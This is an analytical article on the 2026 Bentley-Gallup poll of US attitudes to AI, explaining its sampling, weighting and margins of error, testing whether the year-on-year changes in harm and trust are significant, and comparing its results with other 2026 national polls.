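# The 2026 Bentley-Gallup Survey of American Attitudes to AI

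## How the survey was carried out

The Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey is a yearly poll of US adults by Bentley University, a business-focused university in Waltham, Massachusetts, and the polling company Gallup. In May 2026, 39% of respondents said that artificial intelligence (AI) does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Gallup's article announcing the result, also described falling trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, a growing expectation of job losses, and an especially sharp turn against AI among adults aged 18 to 29.

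### The sponsor and the series

Bentley explained why it runs the survey in *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Initiative*, a profile on the website of AACSB, which accredits business schools. The university believes that business can be a force for good, wanted to know whether Americans agree, and hoped the answers would affect how executives lead. The survey also brings Bentley attention. The university lists coverage in the Wall Street Journal and on CNBC, two panel discussions and a dinner with more than a dozen Boston-area chief executives among the results. A steering committee of Bentley academics and staff leads the project. The survey repeats some questions every year so that answers can be compared, and Bentley and Gallup write the rest together based on that year's topics.

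Bentley, the survey's sponsor, has a point of view, which is a reason to read the results with some care. But its leaning would favour good news about business, and the AI results are mostly bad news. Only 27% of respondents in 2026 trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

The first round of the survey ran in June 2022 under the name "Force for Good", with 5,757 respondents. Bentley University's *Gallup-Bentley Survey Finds Majority of Americans Believe Business Has Positive Impact* covered pay, the environment and companies' public stances on current events, and contained nothing on AI. Bentley and Gallup added questions about AI in the second round, in May 2023, so the series on AI has only four data points.

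For the 2026 wave, Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults between 4 and 11 May, according to its *Bentley University* research page. Bentley and Gallup published the AI results on 28 July, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* (2026) followed a day later. The answers were eleven weeks old by then, so events after mid-May could not have influenced them, though they may have affected how people read the results. The previous wave ran from 5 to 12 May 2025. All four AI waves ran from a Monday to the following Monday in late April or the first half of May, so the time of year is unlikely to explain differences between them.

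### The Gallup Panel

The respondents come from the Gallup Panel, a standing pool of about 100,000 people that Gallup began to build in 2004. The panel is probability-based, which means that Gallup invites people at random and nobody can volunteer. Gallup says it finds them by dialling random landline and mobile numbers or by contacting randomly chosen home addresses. People invited by post sign up with a single-use code. Gallup (2022) adds that members earn about $5 for an average survey and that it recruits throughout the year to replace those who leave.

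Gallup said in 2022 that it sends some of its mailings specifically to homes that probably contain an adult under 30 or a Hispanic adult. US households therefore cannot all have the same chance of selection, although Gallup's methodology page describes their chances as "equal and known". Gallup can correct for the differences afterwards as long as it knows each household's chance.

An opt-in panel, by contrast, consists of people who signed up themselves, often through an advertisement or a customer list. Nobody knows what chance a given American had of joining one, so the usual formula for a margin of error doesn't apply. Jenny Marlar, Gallup's director of survey research, writes that opt-in respondents agree with statements more readily and more often rush or give inconsistent answers, and that research has consistently found probability-based samples more accurate. Gallup has a commercial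 interest in this comparison, since its *Gain Insight Into Your Customers* offers the panel to paying clients with random recruitment as a selling point. But Gallup also runs opt-in surveys, and Marlar defends them for some purposes.

For a typical study, Gallup draws a sample from within the panel and sends extra invitations to groups that tend not to reply. People selected for the Bentley-Gallup survey fill in a web questionnaire, which Gallup calls an "interview" although no interviewer takes part. Gallup notes that most of its other US surveys are telephone polls. People sometimes answer differently by phone than online, so percentages from the Bentley-Gallup survey are not strictly comparable with those from Gallup's telephone polls.

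A web-only survey also leaves out panel members who can't be reached by email. Gallup can reach only about 80,000 of its 100,000 members that way, and it surveys the others by post or telephone when a study calls for it. The waves from 2022 to 2025 ran only on the web. Gallup stressed in its 2022 answers that people without internet access matter most when the topic may be related to internet use. Opinion about AI is plausibly such a topic.

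Gallup then weights the answers, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. Each respondent starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of selection, so people from groups that Gallup deliberately over-invited count for less. Gallup then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the adult population in age, gender, education, race, Hispanic ethnicity and region. For example, if adults under 30 made up a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the respondents, each young respondent would count roughly double. Gallup usually makes these adjustments by raking, which corrects one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until all of them match the population. The population figures come from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey.

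Weighting corrects only the imbalances that Gallup measures and chooses to adjust for. Gallup's standard weighting variables do not include political party or attitudes to technology, although it may add other adjustments for a particular study.

### The three AI questions

The survey's report, Bentley-Gallup (2025), gives the wording of the three questions that matter most here. The first begins "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence…?" and respondents choose one of three endings: more harm than good, equal amounts of harm and good, or more good than harm. The harm share is the percentage who choose "more harm than good", and most headlines about the survey are based on it. In 2026, 52% chose the middle option, "equal amounts of harm and good".

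That middle option probably combines people who have weighed AI carefully and found it balanced with people who don't know. The three percentages for 2026 add up to exactly 100, with no separate share for "don't know". When respondents in the 2025 wave were asked whether higher tariffs do more harm or good, 16% saw an equal mix and another 9% were unsure. On the AI question in the same wave, 57% answered "equal" and none were listed as unsure.

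To measure trust, Gallup asked, "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives the same question without "In general". Bentley-Gallup (2023), which announced the first AI results, lists the possible answers as "a lot", "some", "not much" and "not at all". Gallup combines the first two and reports them as trust. This question has no middle option, so a lukewarm respondent has to choose between "some" and "not much".

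The jobs question also begins "In your opinion" and continues "what type of effect will artificial intelligence have on the total number of jobs", referring to the United States over the next 10 years. Respondents can answer that AI will increase the number, reduce it or "have no impact on the total number of jobs", as quoted in Fox Business' *Study finds 75% of U.S. adults expect job pool to shrink* (2023). Because the question is about the whole country, someone who feels secure at work can still expect the total to fall.

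None of the three questions, as printed, defines artificial intelligence. One person may think of a chatbot and another of a self-driving car or a hiring program, and what people think of can change from year to year while the wording stays the same. The rest of the questionnaire changes too. In 2026 respondents were also asked whether businesses had raised prices more than they needed to, and 80% thought so. If that question came before the one on trust, it could have made some of the answers more negative.

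### Margins of error

Percentages from a survey of a few thousand people will differ from the true national figures through chance alone. The margin of error measures how far chance is likely to move a percentage. It is set at 95% confidence, which means that if Gallup repeatedly drew new samples in the same way, about 95 in every 100 would give a percentage within the margin of the figure that the same method would give for the whole population.

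For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and counts equally, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the percentage written as a fraction and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half. The 2025 wave had 3,007 respondents, which gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 3,007), or about 1.8 percentage points. The published margin is 2.8.

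The gap between the two margins of error comes from the design effect, the factor by which weighting and the sampling method increase a survey's variance compared with a simple random sample. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin of error, so the design effect is (2.8 / 1.79)², or about 2.5. The 3,007 respondents therefore gave about the same precision as a simple random sample of 1,225.

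Unequal weights cause much of this loss. Suppose half of 100 respondents have a weight of 0.5 and half have a weight of 1.5. The heavier 50 then account for three-quarters of the result, so a few unusual people among them can shift it. A standard approximation (n times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of their sum) gives a design effect of 1.25, which means the 100 responses are about as precise as a simple random sample of 80. A design effect of 2.5 implies much more uneven weights than these.

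The table gives the four waves with AI questions. The last two columns follow from the formula above.

| Wave | Dates | Adults | Margin of error, in points | Margin for a simple random sample | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8–15 May | 5,458 | ±1.8 | ±1.3 | 1.8 |
| 2024 | 29 April–6 May | 5,835 | ±2.1 | ±1.3 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 5–12 May | 3,007 | ±2.8 | ±1.8 | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 4–11 May | 3,270 | about ±2.7 (estimate) | ±1.7 | 2.5 (assumed) |

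Gallup's article on the 2026 results doesn't give a margin of error for that year, and neither does its research page, where the full report can be downloaded. The estimate of ±2.7 percentage points assumes that the design effect was the same as in 2025. The margin would be ±2.3 points with the 2023 design effect and ±2.8 with the 2024 one, so the uncertainty is small.

Sample size alone is a poor guide to precision. The 2024 wave had more respondents than the 2023 wave but a wider margin of error. Also in May 2026, AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,117 adults with a margin of error of ±3.8 percentage points, which implies a design effect of about 1.7. The 2025 Bentley-Gallup wave had nearly three times as many respondents as that poll but less than twice its effective sample size.

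The margins of error in the table apply to percentages near 50. They are smaller for percentages closer to 0 or 100, and Bentley-Gallup put the 2025 margin at ±1.7 percentage points for results near 10% or 90%. They are larger for subgroups, which have fewer respondents, and this matters a good deal for the results by age.

A comparison between two years is subject to the error in both. The margin of error on a change is the square root of the sum of the two years' squared margins. For 2025 and 2026 this is √(2.8² + 2.7²), or about 3.9 points, for answers near 50%. Chance could easily produce a shift of two or three points between those years. The eight-point rise in the harm share is about twice the margin.

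### Errors outside the margin

These calculations cover only random sampling error. In the 2023 announcement, Bentley-Gallup warned that question wording and "practical difficulties in conducting surveys" can also add error or bias. The largest practical difficulty is that most people decline to take part. According to Gallup's 2022 answers, about 10% of the people it approaches join the panel, and about 40% of the members it selects complete a typical 15-minute survey that stays open for a week. Together, those rates suggest that about four in every 100 people Gallup approaches end up in the results. Gallup has not tied these general figures to the 2026 wave, but low response rates are ordinary for the field. AP-NORC reported a cumulative response rate of 6.6% for its own May poll.

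A low response rate does not bias the results if the people who respond think like those of the same age, education and background who do not. If their views differ, the error can be large, because the great majority do not respond. Suppose 39% of respondents see more harm than good in AI, but 45% of otherwise similar nonrespondents do. The true figure would then be close to 45%, far outside the margin of error. There is no evidence of such a gap here, but the survey could not detect one.

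Changes over time are more reliable than the figures for any single year. If the panel misses roughly the same kind of person every May, the error largely cancels when Gallup compares one wave with the next. It cancels less fully if the mix of people who drop out changes. Gallup reported in 2022 that members under 30 leave the panel at higher rates than average, as do Black and Hispanic members and those with a high school education or less. Weighting restores these groups to their proper share of the sample, but it doesn't correct for any differences in opinion between the members who stayed and those who left.

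The survey also cannot establish why opinion moved. Anything that changed between the two Mays could have caused a rise, from the products people used to the news they read, and identifying the cause takes other kinds of evidence. The published figures compare the overall results of each wave and do not follow the same individuals from one year to the next. A net rise of eight points could mean that eight in every 100 adults turned against AI and nobody else moved, or that 20 turned against it and 12 moved the other way.

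## The national results on harm and trust

In May 2026, 39% of US adults said that AI does more harm than good, about the same as the 40% who said so in 2023. The share had fallen to 31% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, which is still higher than in either of the first two waves.

| Answer, % of US adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
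|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 40 | 31 | 31 | 39 |
| Equal amounts of harm and good | 50 | 56 | 57 | 52 |
| More good than harm | 10 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly | 21 | 23 | 31 | 27 |
| Trust them "not much" | 41 | 44 | 41 | 42 |
| Trust them "not at all" | 38 | 33 | 28 | 31 |

The 2024 column comes from Gallup's announcement of that year's results, *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the other three years, the "not much" figure is 100% minus the other two trust answers, so it may be off by a point because of rounding.

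The 31% with no trust at all in 2026 is the least certain number in the table. Gallup reports that year's "not at all" share only for adults under 30. The national figure comes from Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops as concern over job losses* (2026), an article on a Turkish news site. The article wrongly dates the earlier 31% harm share to 2023 and gives 11% instead of 12% for "more good than harm" in 2025. The 31% is still plausible, because the "not at all" share rose by 12 points among adults under 30, who make up about a fifth of all adults. That rise alone would lift the national share from 28% to just over 30%.

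Between 2025 and 2026, the share of respondents who said AI does more harm than good rose eight points, while the middle option fell five points and "more good than harm" fell three. Among respondents who saw either more harm or more good, 81% saw more harm in 2026, compared with 80% in 2023, 70% in 2024 and 72% in 2025.

### Which changes exceed chance

Results such as 31% or 27% have slightly smaller margins of error than results near 50%. The adjusted margin is the published margin multiplied by 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the percentage as a fraction. At 10%, this formula gives the same ±1.7 points that Bentley-Gallup published for 2025.

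For the harm share, with the estimated margin of ±2.7 for 2026, the steps are:

- 2025 margin at 31%: 2.8 × 2√(0.31 × 0.69) = 2.6
- 2026 margin at 39%: 2.7 × 2√(0.39 × 0.61) = 2.6
- margin on the change: √(2.6² + 2.6²) = 3.7

The harm share therefore rose by eight points, plus or minus 3.7. If opinion had not changed, two surveys of this kind would show a difference this large less than once in 10,000 tries.

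The same steps for trust are:

- 2025 margin at 31%: 2.6, as above
- 2026 margin at 27%: 2.7 × 2√(0.27 × 0.73) = 2.4
- margin on the change: √(2.6² + 2.4²) = 3.5

Trust fell by four points, slightly more than the 3.5-point margin of error. If opinion had not changed, a difference this large would still appear about one time in 40, so a long questionnaire will often contain one or two such shifts by chance.

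Rounding makes the result on trust less certain. Gallup publishes whole percentages, so a reported fall from 31% to 27% could be a fall from 30.6% to 27.4%, which is 3.2 points and within the margin of error. It could also be a fall of 4.8 points. Rounding doesn't affect the conclusion about the harm share, which rose by at least seven points even allowing for rounding.

The uncertainty in the estimated 2026 margin matters less. The four-point fall in trust would be below the threshold only if the true 2026 margin were wider than about ±3.4 points, which would require a design effect of about 4. The highest design effect in the series so far is 2.7.

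The next table applies the same method to each pair of consecutive waves and to the whole period. A change is statistically significant at the 95% confidence level when it is larger than the number after the ± sign.

| Change in percentage points | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 | 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | −9 ± 2.6 | 0 ± 3.2 | +8 ± 3.7 | −1 ± 3.2 |
| Equal amounts | +6 ± 2.8 | +1 ± 3.5 | −5 ± 3.9 | +2 ± 3.2 |
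| More good than harm | +3 ± 1.8 | −1 ± 2.3 | −3 ± 2.4 | −1 ± 1.9 |
| Trust "some" or "a lot" | +2 ± 2.3 | +8 ± 3.1 | −4 ± 3.5 | +6 ± 2.8 |
| Trust "not at all" | −5 ± 2.6 | −5 ± 3.2 | +3 ± 3.5 | −7 ± 3.0 |

### How much weight the fall in trust can bear

The trust results also call for more caution than the harm results because the rise in trust up to 2025 and the fall after it both depend on that year's figure of 31%, which no other wave confirms. If the 2025 sample happened to be a point or two more trusting than the country, both changes would look larger than they were.

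The harm share was low in both 2024 and 2025, which together had nearly 9,000 respondents. In 2026 it was eight points above the average of those two years, plus or minus 3.1 points.

Some of the fall in trust may also have little to do with AI. In 2025, 31% of respondents trusted the federal government to act in society's best interest, the same share as trusted businesses with AI. In 2026, according to Bentley University, 74% did not trust the federal government, leaving 26%. Opinion of business also slipped. Gallup (2026) found that 61% see businesses as a positive force in people's lives, down from 65%. It also found that 41% trust businesses to act in society's best interest, down from 43% in 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

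So people may have rated businesses lower on AI partly because they had come to trust institutions less in general. That explanation applies less to the harm question, which doesn't mention businesses or government, and answers to that question changed twice as much.

General distrust can't explain why trust on AI is so low to begin with, though. Many Americans who otherwise trust businesses don't trust them on AI. In 2026, trust in businesses on AI was 14 points lower than trust in them to act in society's interest.

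In Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called the earlier "50% increase in public trust over two years" remarkable. He suggested that more people had used AI, that it had improved and that more good uses were emerging. His colleague Mareike Möhlmann, who works on information systems, also thought exposure was building trust.

The 50% increase is relative. Trust rose ten points, from 21% to 31%, which still left 69% with little or no trust. Exposure presumably kept growing after May 2025. In 2026, 70% of adults called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. But trust fell between 2025 and 2026, so exposure alone cannot explain both the rise and the fall.

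### Republicans

Republicans trust businesses on AI more than any other political group does, but their trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year. Gallup describes this as the largest decline of any group.

Gallup's article doesn't include the number of Republicans surveyed, so the six-point fall among them is hard to judge. If they made up three in ten respondents, there were about 900 in 2025 and 980 in 2026. With a design effect of 2.5, the margins of error would be ±5.1 and ±4.7 points, and the margin on the change would be about ±6.9. The fall would be within that margin, so it could be due to chance.

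The evidence for ranking the parties by their decline in trust is even weaker. If Republicans made up three in ten of the sample, trust among everyone else must have fallen by about three points, from roughly 27% to 24%, to produce the national result. The Republican fall would then be three points larger than the fall among everyone else, plus or minus eight, so the figures are compatible with a similar decline in every party.

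The gap in trust levels between Republicans and others is better supported, and it probably reflects attitudes to business more than attitudes to AI. In 2025, 57% of Republicans trusted businesses to act in society's best interest, compared with 39% of both Democrats and independents. In the 2026 wave, 36% of Republicans had a negative view of companies using AI to make ads, compared with 49% of independents and 59% of Democrats, according to Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026). Even so, roughly two in three Republicans have little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly.

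### The claim of two years of improvement

Bentley University sums up the AI findings on its page for the 2026 report: "After two years of improving attitudes toward AI, Americans turn skeptical." Gallup also refers to two years of improving attitudes, and Semafor repeated the claim in the first sentence of its news story.

The trust results fit the claim. The share of Americans who trust businesses "some" or "a lot" rose in both years, although the two-point rise in 2024 was within its margin of error. The "not at all" share is better evidence, because it fell by five points each year, more than chance would explain. In the first year, most of that shift was only to "not much", which gained three points. Gallup calls the improvement in trust "gradual", but eight of the ten points gained came between 2024 and 2025.

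The claim does not fit the harm share, which improved between 2023 and 2024 but did not change in 2025. Bentley-Gallup described the 2025 figure at the time as "unchanged from 2024". The share seeing more good than harm didn't improve in 2025 either.

Concern about particular uses of AI also changed little between 2024 and 2025. The share of respondents who were at least somewhat concerned fell from 85% to 83% for AI in hiring decisions, from 83% to 81% for AI driving vehicles, and from 80% to 78% for AI recommending medical advice. Each fall is too small to distinguish from chance, although all three are in the same direction. Views of harm improved in 2024, and trust improved mostly in 2025.

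"Turn skeptical" is misleading too, since it suggests that Americans were not sceptical before. Even in 2025, when trust was highest, more than two-thirds had little or no trust in businesses on AI, and well over twice as many saw more harm than good as saw more good than harm.

### A return to the 2023 level

In 2026, 39% of Americans said AI does more harm than good, a larger share than in 2024 or 2025 but slightly below the 40% in 2023. Gallup first writes that "More Americans than in past years" hold this view, but later in the article gives the 2023 figure and describes the 39% as "nearly matching" it. In 2026, 52% chose the middle option, compared with 50% in 2023, although Gallup calls the 52% a smaller majority "than in the past".

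The share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good was one point lower in 2026 than in 2023, give or take 3.2 points. The true figure could be anywhere from about two points above the 2023 level to about four below it, so the survey doesn't show that 2026 was either a record high or an improvement on 2023. The 9% who see more good than harm is the lowest figure in the series, but it is statistically indistinguishable from the 10% in 2023.

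A straight line fitted to the four harm shares is nearly flat, falling by 0.3 percentage points a year. Four results are too few to show what a normal year looks like. The lower shares in 2024 and 2025 may have been a temporary dip from a usual level near 40%, or the shares in 2023 and 2026 may both have been unusually high.

The share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good has returned to its 2023 level, but trust in businesses to use AI responsibly is six points higher than it was then, a statistically significant difference. If Harici's figure is right, the share who don't trust businesses at all on this is seven points lower.

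Americans also rate AI's abilities more highly than they did in 2023. The share who say that AI performs worse than people has fallen by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for providing medical advice. Most of the shift was toward saying that AI does these things about as well as people, rather than better. But respondents in 2026 were just as likely as those in 2023 to think AI harmful.

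The share of adults under 30 with a negative view of AI rose from 30% in 2023, below the national average, to 47% in 2026, above it. The national figure was almost the same in both years, so older adults must have become somewhat less negative.

### What the middle option means

A majority of respondents, 52%, still say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Only a minority say it does more harm than good, so describing the result as "Americans think AI does more harm than good" overstates it. Bentley and Gallup have sometimes done this themselves. A heading in the 2025 report reads "Americans continue to see AI as doing more harm than good", although 31% of respondents said so and 57% said it does equal amounts of each.

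Because so many adults think that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, the same answers can be summarised in two very different ways. In 2026, 91% of adults thought that AI does at least as much harm as good, and 61% thought that it does at least as much good as harm. Bentley-Gallup used the second kind of summary in 2023 to compare racial and ethnic groups, reporting that 71% of Asian, 67% of Black, 60% of Hispanic and 59% of White adults saw at least as much good as harm. The remaining 29%, 33%, 40% and 41% saw more harm than good. This kind of summary is legitimate, but it makes a group sound favourable to AI even when few of its members see more good than harm.

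Gallup interpreted the middle answer in 2024 as a belief that AI has a "net neutral effect". The people who gave it were not neutral about everything, however. Gallup reported that 88% of those who saw more harm than good expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, as did 59% of those who saw more good than harm. The national figure was 75%. Since the three groups made up 31%, 13% and 56% of adults, the share m among people in the middle follows from

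0.31 × 88 + 0.13 × 59 + 0.56 × m = 75

which gives about 72%. The same calculation for trust suggests that about 25% of the middle group did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly. The figure was 55% among those who saw more harm and 16% among those who saw more good. In 2024, then, most people who called AI's harm and good equal also expected it to cost jobs, and a sizeable minority had no faith in the companies using it. The group may look different now, since the middle option has lost about four points since then.

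The answer "equal amounts" also doesn't show how large the amounts are. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and wipe out professions can choose the same answer as someone who thinks it makes little difference.

Lack of knowledge probably explains part of the middle group, but not all of it. Among the 9% of adults who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2024, 31% saw more harm than good, 22% saw more good than harm, and 47% were in the middle, compared with 56% of all adults. The share who saw more harm than good was the same as among all adults, so the smaller middle was matched by a larger favourable share. But this subgroup contained only about 500 people, with a margin of error of roughly ±7 points, and they rated their own knowledge.

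The "equal amounts" option also lowers the share of people who call AI harmful, which is 39% in the Bentley-Gallup survey. Some of those who choose it would presumably choose harm if they had to pick a side, and others would choose good. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) offered only two answers and asked about people's day-to-day lives. In that poll, 55% said that AI would do more harm than good and 34% said the opposite.

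## How other national polls compare

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares the Bentley-Gallup survey with four other national surveys from the same year. Our World in Data, the research website Max Roser founded, published the comparison in November. In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. The negative share ranged from 39% to 57%, probably in large part because the pollsters asked different questions and offered different answer options. The evidence on whether opinion has worsened since 2025 is more mixed.

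### The surveys and their questions

Quinnipiac University asked the question that most resembles Bentley-Gallup's. Its interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers between 19 and 23 March and spoke to 1,397 adults. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the interviewers asked whether AI will do more good than harm, or the reverse, in "your day-to-day life". Earlier in the call, respondents had heard AI defined as technology that lets computers do tasks humans typically do. Of the respondents, 55% expected more harm, 34% expected more good and 11% offered no opinion. The margin of error was ±3.3 points, including the design effect.

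ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society instead of daily life. They surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, using Ipsos's probability-based KnowledgePanel. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Strong views were mostly negative, with 17% saying "extremely bad" and 2% saying "extremely good". Ipsos (2026) gave a margin of error of ±2 points for an April poll of almost the same size, so the October margin was probably similar.

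The other two surveys in Roser's comparison offered a middle option, as Bentley-Gallup does. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, surveyed 3,488 members of its probability-based panel from 22 to 28 June. It asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

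The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked what impact AI will have on the United States over the next 10 years. The answer options ran from "very positive" to "very negative", with "equal" in the middle. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves. Between 17 February and 20 March, 42% of 1,330 adults expected a negative impact and 17% a positive one. Between 16 June and 19 July, 39% of 1,320 adults expected a negative impact and 18% a positive one, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points.

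Roser did not include a separate survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February, in which Pew had asked a similar question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one.

The last column of the table leaves out everyone who chose the middle option or gave no opinion.

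| Survey, 2026 | What people judged | Negative, % | Middle option, % | Positive, % | Negative among those who took a side, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley-Gallup, May | Harm and good | 39 | 52 | 9 | 81 |
| Pew Research Center, June | Own concern and excitement | 52 | 37 | 9 | 85 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Impact on society | 40 | 31 | 16 | 71 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US | 39 | 35 | 18 | 68 |
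| Quinnipiac University, March | Harm and good in daily life | 55 | not offered | 34 | 62 |
| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 57 | not offered | 42 | 58 |

The negative share was 39% or 40% on the three questions about AI's overall effects that offered a middle option, and 55% and 57% on the two questions without one. Pew's 52% is the exception, probably because its question is about feelings. Someone can expect AI to do as much harm as good and still be more worried than excited about it.

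AP-NORC also published a poll on AI in October, but it asked about the speed of AI development, so its result doesn't belong in the table. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the US. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) shows that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

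People can want AI to slow down without thinking it does more harm than good. About half of the people in the AP-NORC poll also said it was extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation. The poll's 64% is therefore evidence of unease, but it can't confirm or contradict Bentley-Gallup's 39%.

### Exceptions to the negative pattern

Roser included only surveys with random samples and excluded opt-in polls. To show how inaccurate opt-in polls can be, he cites one in which a fifth of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. The figure was only 3% when Pew put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel.

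Roser's main finding, that negative views outnumber positive ones, is well supported for general questions about AI. Four organisations besides Gallup found the same, using different samples and wording. The size of the gap is much less certain. Roser points out that Pew's ratio of negative to positive views is more than five to one. In the ABC News poll it is 1.4 to one.

A middle option can make this ratio very large because it can leave almost no one in a positive group that was already small. In both the Pew and Bentley-Gallup surveys, 9% gave the positive answer, but 42% called AI good for society when the question had no middle option. The 9% figure is better evidence that few Americans are enthusiastic about AI than that few think it does more good than harm.

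The title of Roser's article, "No matter how you ask", is also too strong. Americans are positive about AI in medicine, for example. In Annenberg's first wave, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries, and 16% expected a negative one. Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas in Annenberg's two waves where positive answers outnumbered negative ones. The next most favorable result was for the effectiveness of government services, with 24% positive and 31% negative. Personal privacy came last, with 6% positive and 69% negative.

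### Views of AI in people's own lives

Americans are also less negative about AI's effect on them personally than about its effect on society. In the October ABC News poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. The same respondents called AI bad for society by a margin of 15 points.

Pew found a smaller difference in February, when 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society and 31% expected one on themselves. The shares expecting a positive impact were 16% for society and 23% for themselves, so negative answers outnumbered positive ones on both questions. A Fox News poll of voters in November 2025 showed a similar gap, with 50% calling AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% calling it good for society in general (Balara, 2025, *How do voters feel about AI?*).

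Questions about tools that people already use get the most favourable answers. Pew asked whether chatbots help or hurt five aspects of people's lives.

| Effect of using chatbots, % of all adults | Helps | Hurts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 30 | 5 | 14 |
| How informed they are | 28 | 5 | 16 |
| Creativity | 21 | 11 | 17 |
| Happiness | 8 | 5 | 36 |
| Relationships | 6 | 7 | 35 |

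These percentages understate how satisfied users are, because they include the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots. Among the 49% who do, about six in ten said chatbots help their productivity and one in ten said chatbots hurt it.

People who use AI more are less negative about it. In Annenberg's second wave, 29% of frequent users expected AI to have a positive impact on the US and 29% expected a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, the figures were 9% and 54%. This doesn't show that using AI improves people's opinion of it, since people who dislike AI are likely to avoid it.

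Quinnipiac's result doesn't fit the pattern. Its question was about people's own day-to-day lives, yet 55% expected more harm than good. One possible reason is that the question was about what AI "will" do, so respondents had to make a prediction as well as judge their experience so far. "Day-to-day life" may also bring to mind things that people cannot opt out of, such as fake videos or an employer's use of AI, while a question about chatbots concerns a tool they have chosen to use.

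### Why 39% and 55% need not conflict

Bentley-Gallup offers a middle option, which people who lean slightly towards harm can choose. Quinnipiac did not offer one, so its harm share could be much higher even if both pollsters had reached people with identical opinions.

A short calculation shows how the two results could fit together. Among people who took a side in the Quinnipiac poll, 55 out of 89, or 62%, chose harm. Suppose Gallup had removed its middle option and a fraction m of the 52% who chose it had moved to harm, with the rest moving to good. The harm share would equal Quinnipiac's if

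39 + 52 × m = 62

which gives m = 0.44. The results would match if about 44% of the middle group leaned towards harm and 56% leaned towards good.

The calculation shows only that the results are compatible. Any Quinnipiac figure from 39% (if nobody in the middle group leaned towards harm) to 91% (if everybody did) would also have been compatible. Because of sampling error in the Quinnipiac poll alone, the share of the middle group that would have to lean towards harm could be anywhere from about 37% to 50%. Matching the October ABC News poll, which asked about society, would require about 36%.

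The two pollsters also asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked what AI will do in people's daily lives, while Gallup asked what AI does, without limiting the question to daily life. Quinnipiac used live interviewers in March, and Gallup used a web form in May. Any of these differences could have moved the answers by several points, so 44% is not an estimate of what the middle group thinks.

### What a middle option does to answers

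Researchers can measure the effect directly by offering the middle option to only a random half of a sample. Stanley Presser and Howard Schuman did this with national samples in *The Measurement of a Middle Position in Attitude Surveys* (1980), on subjects other than AI. Many more people took the middle position when the question offered it. The balance between the two opposing sides usually stayed much the same, and people with weaker feelings were more likely to be affected.

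In *Experiments with the Middle Response Alternative in Survey Questions* (1987), George Bishop found that people who choose a middle option would not necessarily divide in the same way as everyone else if they had to take a side. He also found that where the middle option appears in the list can change the result.

The warning seems to apply to AI. If Bentley-Gallup's middle group divided in the same proportions as the people who took a side, a version without the middle option would give a harm share of 81%. Quinnipiac and ABC News found much lower shares. Unless other differences between the polls explain the gap, people in the middle are considerably less negative than those who choose a side.

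In June and July, Annenberg found the same negative share as Bentley-Gallup, 39%, but twice the positive share, 18% compared with 9%. Annenberg let people answer "somewhat positive", and 10% did. Bentley-Gallup offers no mild answers, so some people who are slightly favourable probably choose "equal amounts". If so, its question undercounts mild approval more than mild disapproval.

Offering "don't know" as an answer can also affect a survey's results. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,128 US adults whether the benefits of AI for society outweigh the drawbacks. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 20% said the two were about equal and 19% said they didn't know. In the Bentley-Gallup survey three months earlier, 57% chose the middle option, and there was no separate "don't know" share. The comparison is rough because YouGov uses an opt-in panel and also offered "somewhat"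 answers, but it supports the suspicion that some of Bentley-Gallup's middle group have no real opinion.

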